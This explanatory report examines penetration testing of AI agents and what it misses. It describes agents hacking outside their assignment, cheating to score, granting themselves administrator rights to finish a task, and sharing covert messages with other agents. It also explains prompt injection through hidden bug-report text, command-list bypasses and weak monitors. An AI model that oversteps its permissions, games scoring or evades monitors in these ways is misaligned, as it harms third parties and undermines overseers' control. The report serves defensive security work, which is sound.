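Others emphasize models that go beyond their authority to finish a task. The spreadsheet agent is some of the best evidence for this view, because its task had nothing to do with hacking. Before the July tests began, training had also strengthened the main model's habit of trying to probe its surroundings. OpenAI found that these attempts became more frequent during a part of training in which the model was sometimes rewarded for succeeding by forbidden means.

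The ExploitGym results also suggest that difficulty drove agents to look for another route. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Time may also have mattered, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board, and an agent may spend longer on a task it can't solve.

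Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by *Fortune*, describes an argument about the scoring. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and an agent that cheats goes undetected with probability q. Its expected score from cheating is then q, which beats an honest failure however small q is. If getting caught costs c points, the expected score becomes:

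q − c(1 − q)

Cheating is now worthwhile only when q is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the agent would need a better than even chance of escaping detection.

The July runs were tests, and a test score doesn't normally change the model, so ExploitGym's scoring can't have taught the agents to cheat. Training tasks with similar scoring more plausibly could, and an Anthropic experiment reported by Financiarul supports this. After researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes, it broke rules more readily in new simulations, and in one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

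The model's training also explains why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. The other two views can't explain this, although a sealed connection would have kept the agent away from the company. Still, the models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions and harnesses. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were in scope, and OpenAI's customer instructions and harness sharply reduced attacks in its experiments. Neither company can rely on these measures alone, because AISI's agents sometimes attacked even when their instructions ruled it out.

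The three views support different repairs, and a company can make all of them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That is true of models that exceed their authority, but the reply doesn't address the criticism of the decision on 27 June. The responders that day had an accurate alert and a correct explanation of its source. A pause would not have required a better sandbox or a better-behaved model, and it would have given OpenAI two weeks to find the rest before the agents reached Hugging Face.

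## What does a penetration test of an agent find?

After the September breach, OpenAI told agents to attack its defences, which was a kind of penetration test. Security teams have an established procedure for such tests, and most of it also applies to agents.

### The four stages

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to the procedure in 2008. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, divide a test into four stages. A test of the invoice agent could go like this:

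1. Planning: the testers and the company agree in writing on what the testers may attack, which systems are off limits and when they must stop. The agreement might cover the agent and the accounts program but exclude the bank. Nobody tests anything yet.
2. Discovery: the testers gather information about the target and list its possible weaknesses, partly by comparing its software with databases of known flaws. They might learn which login the agent uses and who can file a bug report.
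3. Attack: the testers try to exploit each possible weakness. A successful attempt often gives them only a little access, such as a view of a settings file, so they return to discovery with what they have learned and look for the next step.
4. Reporting: the testers keep logs and update managers throughout. Their final report describes each weakness, rates the risk and recommends a repair.

Penetration testers alternate between discovering flaws and attacking them, whereas a vulnerability scanner only looks for signs of known flaws and often raises false alarms. The testers look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any one flaw. This takes skilled people a long time and can damage the target, so Scarfone and colleagues suggest that testing a network once a year may be enough, with scans, which take less work, in between. They also advise retesting an application after any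 significant change. A developer may replace an agent's model several times a year, so the results of an annual test could soon be out of date.

### What changes when the target is an agent

An ordinary program accepts input in a limited number of places, such as a form or a network connection, but an agent can receive instructions through anything it reads. For the invoice agent, that includes bug reports, customers' emails, code comments and error messages from its tools. During discovery, the testers therefore have to list every source of text the agent reads and find out who can write to it.

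The list of targets grows too:

- Tools: an attacker may not need to break into the payment system if the agent will call the payment tool with the attacker's account number.
- Memory: if the agent saves a false statement about a supplier, that statement can mislead it in later sessions.
- Credentials: the agent may hold passwords or tokens that also work elsewhere.
- Host: the agent's commands run on a machine that may store other people's data.

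AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in its guidance *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* that generic scanners miss flaws in how agents fill in tool requests or pass work to one another. Testing each agent separately also misses these handoff flaws. AWS recommends its own AI-driven testing product, so it has an interest in pointing out what other tools miss. But it also tells customers to manually add scenarios for prompt injection, poisoned memory and ways around human approval, because its product doesn't fully cover them.

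The attack stage becomes less predictable, since the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. This also makes repairs harder to confirm. Scarfone and colleagues say a follow-up test can verify a repair only if it copies the original test exactly. With an agent, even an exact copy can miss a flaw that is still there. Suppose an injection works one time in five. A single repeat would fail 80 per cent of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. Testers would need 14 failures in a row to bring the chance of missing the flaw below 5 per cent.

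### Testing with and without the code

Testers can read the program's source code in a white-box test, but in a black-box test they see only how the program responds. Scarfone and colleagues consider white-box methods more efficient for finding flaws in custom software, but these methods can't reveal faults in the connections between components or mistakes made during installation. Many tests combine white-box and black-box methods.

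Testers with full access to an agent's code can see which tools it has and how the harness checks its commands, but they still have to run the agent to find out how the model will respond to a particular bug report.

The testers' access can also differ from what they assume an attacker has. In IBM's test of the bug-report assistant, the testers could read the code but looked for attacks that didn't require seeing it. Eykholt and colleagues say this access only saved time, because a determined attacker could learn similar information by experimenting with the assistant.

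### IBM's two tests

IBM Research tested both products in 2025 and published the results in May 2026. Earlier research had focused on open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether companies' internal reviews and stricter coding standards had made proprietary agents safer.

| | Bug-report assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Someone who can file bug reports, or someone who can also change the code | A user with ordinary access to the platform |
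| Testers' access | Source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate copy of the service | The platform's design interface |
| Weaknesses | Prompt injection, faulty command checks, poor isolation | Unrestricted code execution, poor isolation, leftover secrets and data |
| Consequence | Manipulated repairs, control of a container and access to copies of other projects | Control of a container and a risk of leaking data between users |

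The assistant works on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs. When a developer tags a bug report, one or more agents read it along with a copy of the project and suggest where the bug is. The system chooses a suggestion by majority vote or by using another model as a judge. More agents then write possible fixes, a model picks one, and the developer reviews it.

The assistant checked a bug report by comparing its error messages with a copy of the code, without trying to reproduce the bug. A false report could lead it to edit that copy until the two matched. The original project stayed intact, but the assistant then proposed a repair for an invented fault. When an injection failed, the assistant often posted a detailed reply, so an attacker could refine the injection on their own project and then use it on somebody else's.

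An attacker could also write a bug report that made the assistant run commands of their choice on the machine that hosted it. The container allowed outgoing connections, which the testers used to control it from outside. It also had access to cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant. If the live service had the same settings, someone allowed only to report bugs could have read code from projects they had no permission to see.

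The second product lets users build and publish chatbot agents using a library of tools. The testers excluded cases where a user deliberately builds a harmful agent, because these wouldn't show a fault in the platform. They asked whether a user's code could reach anything beyond that user's own agent.

Two of the platform's tools ran any Python code the user wanted on the provider's machines. When the testers asked an agent for code that would give them remote control, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging page that ran users' code without involving the model, so a more cautious model would not have stopped an attack through that page.

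Inside the container, the testers found no limits on outgoing traffic. They also found security certificates, details of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent, but users can't repair the provider's container.

The IBM team regularly carries out penetration tests, and Eykholt and colleagues don't claim that these two products are representative. They also don't report how many attempts each attack took. The tests prove that serious faults can survive a company's internal reviews, but they can't show how often this happens.

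### Why the existing safeguards failed

Afterwards, the testers asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The assistant's developers pointed to user approval, since a person has to tag a report before any agent reads it. But GitHub shows that person a formatted version of the report, while the assistant reads the underlying text, which can contain instructions that don't appear on the page. Even if every word were visible, the person would be approving the report before the agent had chosen what to do.

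The assistant also had a list of permitted commands. Its developers had started with the commands that agents often used in benchmark tasks and left out obviously dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. But some common commands have little-known features that can start other programs, and the developers had blocked one of these features but missed others. A fixed list may suit a program that issues the same few commands, but an agent can write new combinations, and the developers would have to foresee all of them.

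A development team's agents could run code that a stranger had influenced, on existing cloud infrastructure that the team had assumed was secure enough for them. The infrastructure's monitoring raised no alarm because the agents' commands came from a trusted internal service.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four kinds of control:

- Sandboxing: treat all code that an agent runs as untrusted, give it as few permissions as possible and let it contact only approved destinations.
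- Access control: decide each tool call by its context, including who made the request, which project it concerns and how sensitive the data is.
- Filtering: check text before it reaches the agent, and check the agent's tool calls and replies before they take effect.
- Logging: record the agent's reasoning and actions, so that developers can find out why it misbehaved.

The first two would have helped most in the assistant's case. If the container had been able to contact only approved destinations and read only its current project, an attacker who got past every other check would still have been confined to that project. Filtering is less dependable because an attacker can rewrite a blocked instruction until it gets through.

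### The OpenClaw review

To see whether agent security had improved since 2025, the IBM team examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands and use a web browser on its owner's computer.

The researchers found several layers of protection in OpenClaw. The owner can specify who may give it instructions, and its tools can run in Docker containers. One service checks add-ons for malware, and a separate program looks for risky settings. OpenClaw's developers had also reported formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a design has certain properties. But they had withdrawn the files, so the researchers couldn't establish what had been proved.

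These protections are hard to configure. Rules can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and some rules override others. An owner can easily write a valid rule that allows something they meant to forbid. An automatic check may miss the mistake because it has no information about what the owner intended.

A more basic problem is that OpenClaw's main session runs outside the sandbox by default, usually with all its owner's permissions, so it can change its own settings and program files. A hostile instruction on a web page could, in theory, make it turn off its own protections. The researchers infer this from the design and don't report carrying out such an attack. They argue that no patch can fully remove the risk, because it comes from letting the agent act as its owner. Moving the main session into a sandbox would reduce the danger, but OpenClaw could do less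 of what people install it for.

The review is weak evidence about whether proprietary agents have improved, because it covers a different, open-source product and relies on a design analysis. The researchers chose OpenClaw because companies often copy or build on influential open-source agents. Tencent, Moonshot AI and several other Chinese companies offer products based on OpenClaw.

### 130 attacks, one attempt each

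Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, tried to compare agents on a common set of attacks. They built a fictional university information system with seven agents, one of which passed students' requests to the others. They built one version with the AutoGen framework and another with CrewAI, and ran each on five models. They tested each of the ten combinations with 13 attacks, for a total of 130 cases. Seven attacks asked agents to reveal their instructions or tools, and most of the others tried to reach restricted data or network addresses.

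| Framework | Cases | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 65 | 34 | 52.3% |
| CrewAI | 65 | 20 | 30.8% |

The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The design also has flaws that a current study could repeat.

Each attack was tried only once on each combination of model and framework. Amazon's Nova Pro refused the most attacks, 12 out of 26, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 refused the fewest, ten each. If all five models had the same 41.5 per cent chance of refusing any attack, the best and worst would still typically differ by about six refusals through luck alone, so a gap of two gives no reason to prefer one model to another.

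The difference between the frameworks is larger, but 11 of the 13 attacks used different wording for each framework. One addressed the coordinating agent in CrewAI and a specialist agent in AutoGen. On the two attacks with identical wording, the models refused five out of ten times in AutoGen and three out of ten in CrewAI, which is too few cases to tell whether the framework itself affects refusals.

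Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's better result to its design. An AutoGen agent must explicitly decide to hand over a task, and it passes on the whole conversation, so the next agent has another chance to recognise an attack. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns the work and may summarise the request, which can remove suspicious details. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require many attempts with the same wording in both frameworks.

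The scoring was also broad. An attack counted as successful if the agent attempted a prohibited action, even if something else blocked it. An agent that got stuck in a loop counted as having refused. In CrewAI, Grok 2 invented the contents of a web page and a file it had never opened, and the results list both as successful attacks. A developer would want to separate these outcomes, since an agent that loops or invents content needs different repairs from one that refuses.

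### Later tests and repeated attempts

A larger study followed in April 2026. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five products based on it with 205 cases in 13 categories. Attack success rates ranged from 16 per cent for MiniMax's MaxClaw to 55 per cent for Tencent's QClaw.

That ranking mixes the effects of the products and their models. QClaw, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V. Comparing OpenClaw with Moonshot's KimiClaw is more informative because both ran on the same model, Kimi-K2.5. Attempts to move from one computer to another succeeded in 8 per cent of cases in OpenClaw and 67 per cent in KimiClaw, or roughly one and eight successes in about a dozen cases each. The sample is small, but the difference supports the view that the software around a model can greatly change the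 risk.

Wang and colleagues report just over 1,200 rounds of testing, about one for each case and product, so chance could still affect the results. Many of the successful attacks involved requests to inspect a computer or network. Attackers make such requests to prepare a break-in and administrators make them to find faults, so an agent that refused them all would score well but be of little use to administrators.

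*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

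If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exploiting a weakness, a single attempt would miss it 99.5 per cent of the time, but an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance depends on the attacker, since a few skilled participants seem to have produced a disproportionate share of the successes.

Attackers in the competition also had unusual advantages, since they could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to provoke. But they couldn't continue the attack over several exchanges, as a real attacker might. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

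The organisers planned to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on the harnesses that companies use in their products. Such a contest can reveal faults in the surrounding software that tests in simulated scenarios would miss.

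Researchers can also directly measure how much results vary between runs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 100 runs per model with the same target and instructions. In that study the AI agents were the attackers, but the same design would also work for testing an agent's defences.

### What developers gain from a test

A penetration test can settle whether a weakness matters. Before IBM's test, the assistant's developers could argue that a person had approved every report and that the command list would stop anything dangerous. Afterwards, they had an example of a report that got past both protections and gave an outsider control of their container.

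The test also showed how smaller faults combined. If the prompt injection had worked but the command check had held, the attacker could have influenced a repair, which the developer might still have rejected. If the command check had failed in a well-isolated container, the attacker would have gained little beyond one project. Someone who reviewed these faults separately could have rated each as tolerable. The route from a bug report to other people's code becomes clear only when a tester follows all of it. The developers can then choose which fault to fix, since fixing any one of them closes that particular route.

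A refusal rate of 30.8 per cent shows a developer that something is wrong but not which part of the system to change. IBM's testers could point to the command check, the open network connection and the shared storage. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to look for the underlying cause as well, which may be a faulty procedure. The assistant's developers had chosen commands based on what the agent needed for its benchmark tasks, but they also needed to ask what else each command could do.

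Many of these faults are old. The 2008 guide lists the categories that cover most weaknesses exploited in penetration tests, including misconfigured security settings and failure to check input properly. The open containers belong to the first category and the faulty command check to the second. This supports Eykholt and colleagues' view that many agent weaknesses are familiar. Developers can fix them with established methods, without waiting for new research on AI.

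Prompt injection fits this argument less well. It resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which a database treats a user's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, as Nguyen and Husain did in their university system. A language model has no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart. Developers can still reduce the damage by fixing the familiar faults around the model, because an injected instruction can do only what the agent's tools and permissions allow.

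Those repairs require security knowledge that many agent developers don't have. Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that developers can add with a simple call from the agent's code.

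## Which agent threats does a penetration test fail to detect?

After a developer repairs the faults listed in a penetration test report, the testers may try again and fail to get in. This suggests that the agent's defences have improved, but it does not show whether anyone at the company would notice an attacker who did get in. The two questions need separate answers because how hard a system is to enter does not determine how closely the company watches it.

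### Would anyone notice?

IBM's testers got into one product whose cloud infrastructure was monitored for unusual behaviour, but the monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity. Eykholt and colleagues explain that this was because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services, not from outside internet addresses. Checking where activity comes from is a sensible way to detect attacks on a conventional program, since an attacker usually has to connect from outside. With an agent, the attacker only has to supply text that leads the agent to issue the commands itself from a trusted internal service.

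Ordinary logs record what an agent does to the machines around it, but the IBM team found that developers didn't always log the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. A large product can also spread one task over several machines and services, which makes the pieces harder to connect. Monitoring rarely stopped an action before it took effect, because checking each one first would have slowed the agent down.

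This finding was a by-product of the tests. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how many of the testers' actions should have raised an alert, so they provide an example of failed detection but no detection rate.

Many penetration tests can't provide a rate either. If the security staff know the dates, they may watch more closely than usual, or dismiss a real alert as the testers' work. If the testers never get in, they leave little to detect, so tests of well-defended systems produce the least evidence about monitoring. A company learns more if it keeps the dates from its security staff and afterwards compares their alerts with a timed list of everything the testers did. An accurate alert is not enough if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI found when its staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026.

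### Twenty attacks out of twenty

Suppose the testers carry out 20 attacks on the invoice agent and the security staff detect all of them. If the attacks are independent and the true detection rate is 86 per cent, the chance of a perfect score is 0.86²⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A perfect score therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the detection rate is above about 86 per cent, so the staff could still be missing almost one attack in seven. To demonstrate a rate of 99 per cent with the same confidence, they would have to detect about 300 attacks in a row, and few penetration tests include that many.

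The calculation also assumes that the 20 attacks resemble those a real attacker would choose. If they all began with a hostile bug report, the score is poor evidence about attacks that begin with a hostile email. Testers and the people who write detection rules may work from the same published lists of attacks, which would make the score look better than it should.

### The false alarms a test doesn't count

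A detector that catches 99 per cent of harmful tool calls and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless ones sounds excellent. But suppose only one tool call in 10,000 is harmful. In a million tool calls, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are correct, or about 1 per cent. In general, if π is the share of tool calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is:

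πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At five minutes per alert, the staff would spend about 840 hours finding those 99 tool calls. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless calls.

A penetration test doesn't measure f, because f depends on harmless activity and the testers produce hostile activity. A detector that flagged every tool call would get a perfect score. IBM's team tested the bug-report assistant in an isolated copy without its normal users, so no ordinary work could trigger false alarms. Even on a live system, a test lasting a few days covers only a small sample of ordinary work, and someone would have to check whether each alert was false.

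Benchmarks for monitoring software have a related weakness. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that misuse is far more common in them than in practice, so scores based on the share of correct alerts are a poor guide to real use. It recommends starting from the number of alerts that staff have time to review. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were for safe runs. If harmful runs are rarer in a company's ordinary work than in the researchers' data, its share of false alarms will be higher.

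To measure f, a company has to run the detector on ordinary work. Anthropic did this for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that sends risky tool calls to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for two versions:

| Version | Harmless tool calls wrongly blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
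| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then a slower check of whatever it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 actions, so the full version's true figure could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The quick filter would do better in a penetration test because it misses less. Anthropic chose the full version because the quick filter would have interrupted harmless work about 20 times as often.

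If one tool call in 10,000 were harmful, only about 2 per cent of the full version's blocks would be correct. That is tolerable because a false alarm does little harm here. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, and a person becomes involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The same false-alarm rate could overwhelm a security team that had to investigate every alert.

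### An agent can overstep without an attacker

Penetration testers begin by choosing an attacker and asking what that person could gain, so they have no reason to test how the agent handles a harmless request from an honest user.

Such requests can still go wrong. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task.

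These cases involved no hostile text, so a prompt injection test would have missed them. They are also hard to detect because the agent uses access it already has and each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

A penetration test still helps indirectly. The container that IBM's testers took over would have given an overeager agent the same access to other people's projects, and tighter permissions would restrict both attackers and agents. But the test can't show how often an agent would use that access unprompted. Testers may also overlook routes that no attacker would want, such as the time on a social media post.

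### Results go out of date

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt and its tools, and a developer can change any of them the day after the test. The effect of changing the model can be large. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested four of Google's Gemini models against the same automated attacker in 100 scenarios:

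| Model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |

A company that tested its agent with Argon and then switched to a cheaper Flash model would lose most of that resistance without changing any of its own code. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much resistance changes between models. Resistance after 150 attempts rose sharply between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash but hardly at all between 3.7 and 3.8.

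A comparison of agents can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an outside evaluation of the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published it on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of the Codex feature in the comparison, which Anthropic acknowledged could change the results.

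OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can also combine to create a security gap. People may not think to retest, because each change looks too small to matter.

Some findings still hold when the model changes. For example, a container that doesn't limit outgoing traffic has that fault whichever model runs inside it. A useful report would therefore separate infrastructure faults from weaknesses in the model's behaviour, and record the exact model, prompt and tools behind each result, so that the developer can see which findings may no longer hold after a change.

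### The same input can produce different actions

Security testers usually expect a given input to produce the same result each time. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, by Hussein Bahmad, a penetration testing manager at the security company NVISO, describes a case where this expectation failed. A team launched a chatbot that was never supposed to reveal its instructions, and it passed an automated set of known attacks. Two days later, a user extracted the instructions with a variation that the set didn't include. Bahmad argues that more test cases won't solve the problem because testers can't list every possible input or acceptable response. This is a practitioner's argument based on one anecdote, but it is consistent with the variation between repeated runs that other researchers have measured.

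An agent may reach the same harmful result through different commands each time, so a detection rule that caught the commands in the test may miss the ones the agent uses in the same attack a month later.

Bahmad proposes setting limits on what the agent may do and testing those limits. The invoice agent could word a message to a supplier in countless ways, but it should never pay an account that isn't on the approved list. Ordinary software can enforce that rule outside the model, and testers can check the software by conventional methods. This works well for harms that people can describe precisely in advance. It is harder to write a rule that prevents harms such as giving a customer misleading advice.

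### Slow activity and groups of agents

A penetration test has a time limit and a list of permitted targets, so it can miss behaviour that develops over weeks or involves several agents. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traced this habit to training, where agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems, either as a memory aid or to see how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, concluded that they weren't alone, and began using the same place to collaborate.

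During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply. A short test early in that run might have found only a few harmless-looking notes, and a test of a single agent wouldn't have found any collaboration.

Automated tools don't necessarily fill this gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reviews a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. PyRIT sends hostile prompts to a model, scores the text of the reply and can adjust its next prompt in response. The reviewers found several limits:

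- It can't observe whether an agent actually made a tool call.
- It doesn't track the agent's internal state, such as a false statement saved in its memory.
- It tests only one target at a time, so it can't examine how agents work together.
- It can hold long conversations but has no built-in way to detect drift, a gradual change in behaviour.

Suppose PyRIT sends the invoice agent a false bill. The agent pays it, then replies that it can't help with the request. PyRIT would probably record a refusal. It could also record a successful attack if the agent claimed to have made a payment that never went through.

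The Cloud Security Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing replies to hostile prompts at 80 per cent, but its support for checking what the whole agent does at 40 per cent. These are the reviewers' broad estimates, not measured success rates. A skilled tester can overcome some of these limits by connecting PyRIT to the harness's logs or to a simulated environment. The reviewers also note that PyRIT stores every exchange, so a tester can write a separate analysis to look for drift. Without this extra work, an automated test would mainly check what the model writes.

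### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks gets easier to pass as developers train their models to resist it, but a real attacker can see which attempts fail and change the next one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some of which were meant to stop users from bypassing a model's own rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, so their results describe a worst case.

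Kurakin and colleagues report that by late 2026 the early fixed attacks no longer worked on leading models. But their adaptive attacker got past Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, in 34 of the 100 scenarios. Three leading open models each resisted it in only one scenario.

The result also depends on the attacker's ability. Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, but 87 when Argon itself ran them. A perfect score may therefore mean only that the attacker was too weak.

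The 34 scenarios don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections outside the model. They also counted an attack as successful if it made the model perform an action unrelated to the user's request, even a harmless one, and a model might be more likely to refuse an obviously dangerous action.

*AutoDojo* (2026) illustrates how testing against a fixed list of attacks can make a useless defence look good. Its fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so a product that did nothing would appear to stop almost all of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because the models were vulnerable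 to them, so it overstates the average risk.

An adaptive test can also fail because the attack has no partial successes to learn from. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against an adaptive attack, but in most combinations of model and defence the attack never succeeded even partly. The paper rightly concludes that this is not evidence of resistance and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Similar caution applies to the independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, compared with 5.83 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent setting in Codex. But the evaluators had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The result is good evidence about attacks carried over from another model, but much weaker evidence about attacks developed against auto mode itself.

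Some defences outside the model may work even when an attack succeeds in manipulating the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That supports Bahmad's case for limits outside the model. But finding a secret in a reply is much easier for a filter than checking whether a payment is legitimate, so the result may not extend to everything an agent does.

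### Retesting after every change

Continuous automated testing addresses outdated results. The developer repeats a set of attacks whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and holds back the change if the agent does worse. The Cloud Security Alliance considers PyRIT well suited to this because it can run automatically as part of a software update. OpenAI goes further and recommends having agents constantly try to break an organisation's most important security rules.

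After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September 2026, OpenAI had other agents attack its defences. The flaws they found are good evidence that such testing can uncover faults, but there is less evidence that it prevents incidents over time. If the developer repeats the same attacks for a year, the agent may improve only against those attacks. The attacking model also has to improve as the agent does, since a weak one could miss faults.

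### Exercises with the defenders

In a joint exercise, the testers tell the defenders what they did, the defenders check which of those actions they noticed, and both try again after the repairs. This tests detection directly, which an ordinary penetration test may not do.

A two-week pilot by Anthropic and Apollo Research followed this pattern, with the auto mode classifier as the defender. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the ones the classifier missed. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

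The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Because the classifier was tested on unseen attacks, this is fairly strong evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. But the pilot tested software, so it doesn't show whether a human security team would improve as much, or how quickly the team would respond to an alert.

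### Planting a known danger

A company can also plant imitation attacks in ordinary work without telling the people who are supposed to notice them. This measures how well they detect attacks under normal conditions, when they are tired or busy.

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. That could mean they are careless, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

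The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the auto mode classifier caught 937 (89 per cent). The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's didn't change. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point.

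The participants worked in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own data at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is so large that neither factor is likely to reverse it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

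The company can use planted activity to measure how often it misses threats, but it needs ordinary work to measure false alarms. The planted activity also has to be convincing, because an agent that recognises it as an imitation may behave differently.

### Testing an honest request

Stress tests without an attacker check whether an agent will overstep on its own. The best evidence that they work comes from AISI's simulated hacking challenges, which revealed GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks before the model's public release. The same approach can test a detector by giving the agent ambiguous requests and checking whether the detector flags the agent when it goes too far.

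A test's results can depend heavily on the requests it uses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test of auto mode with 128 scenarios, such as clearing out old files or restarting a service. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Anthropic reported 17 and 0.4 per cent, respectively.

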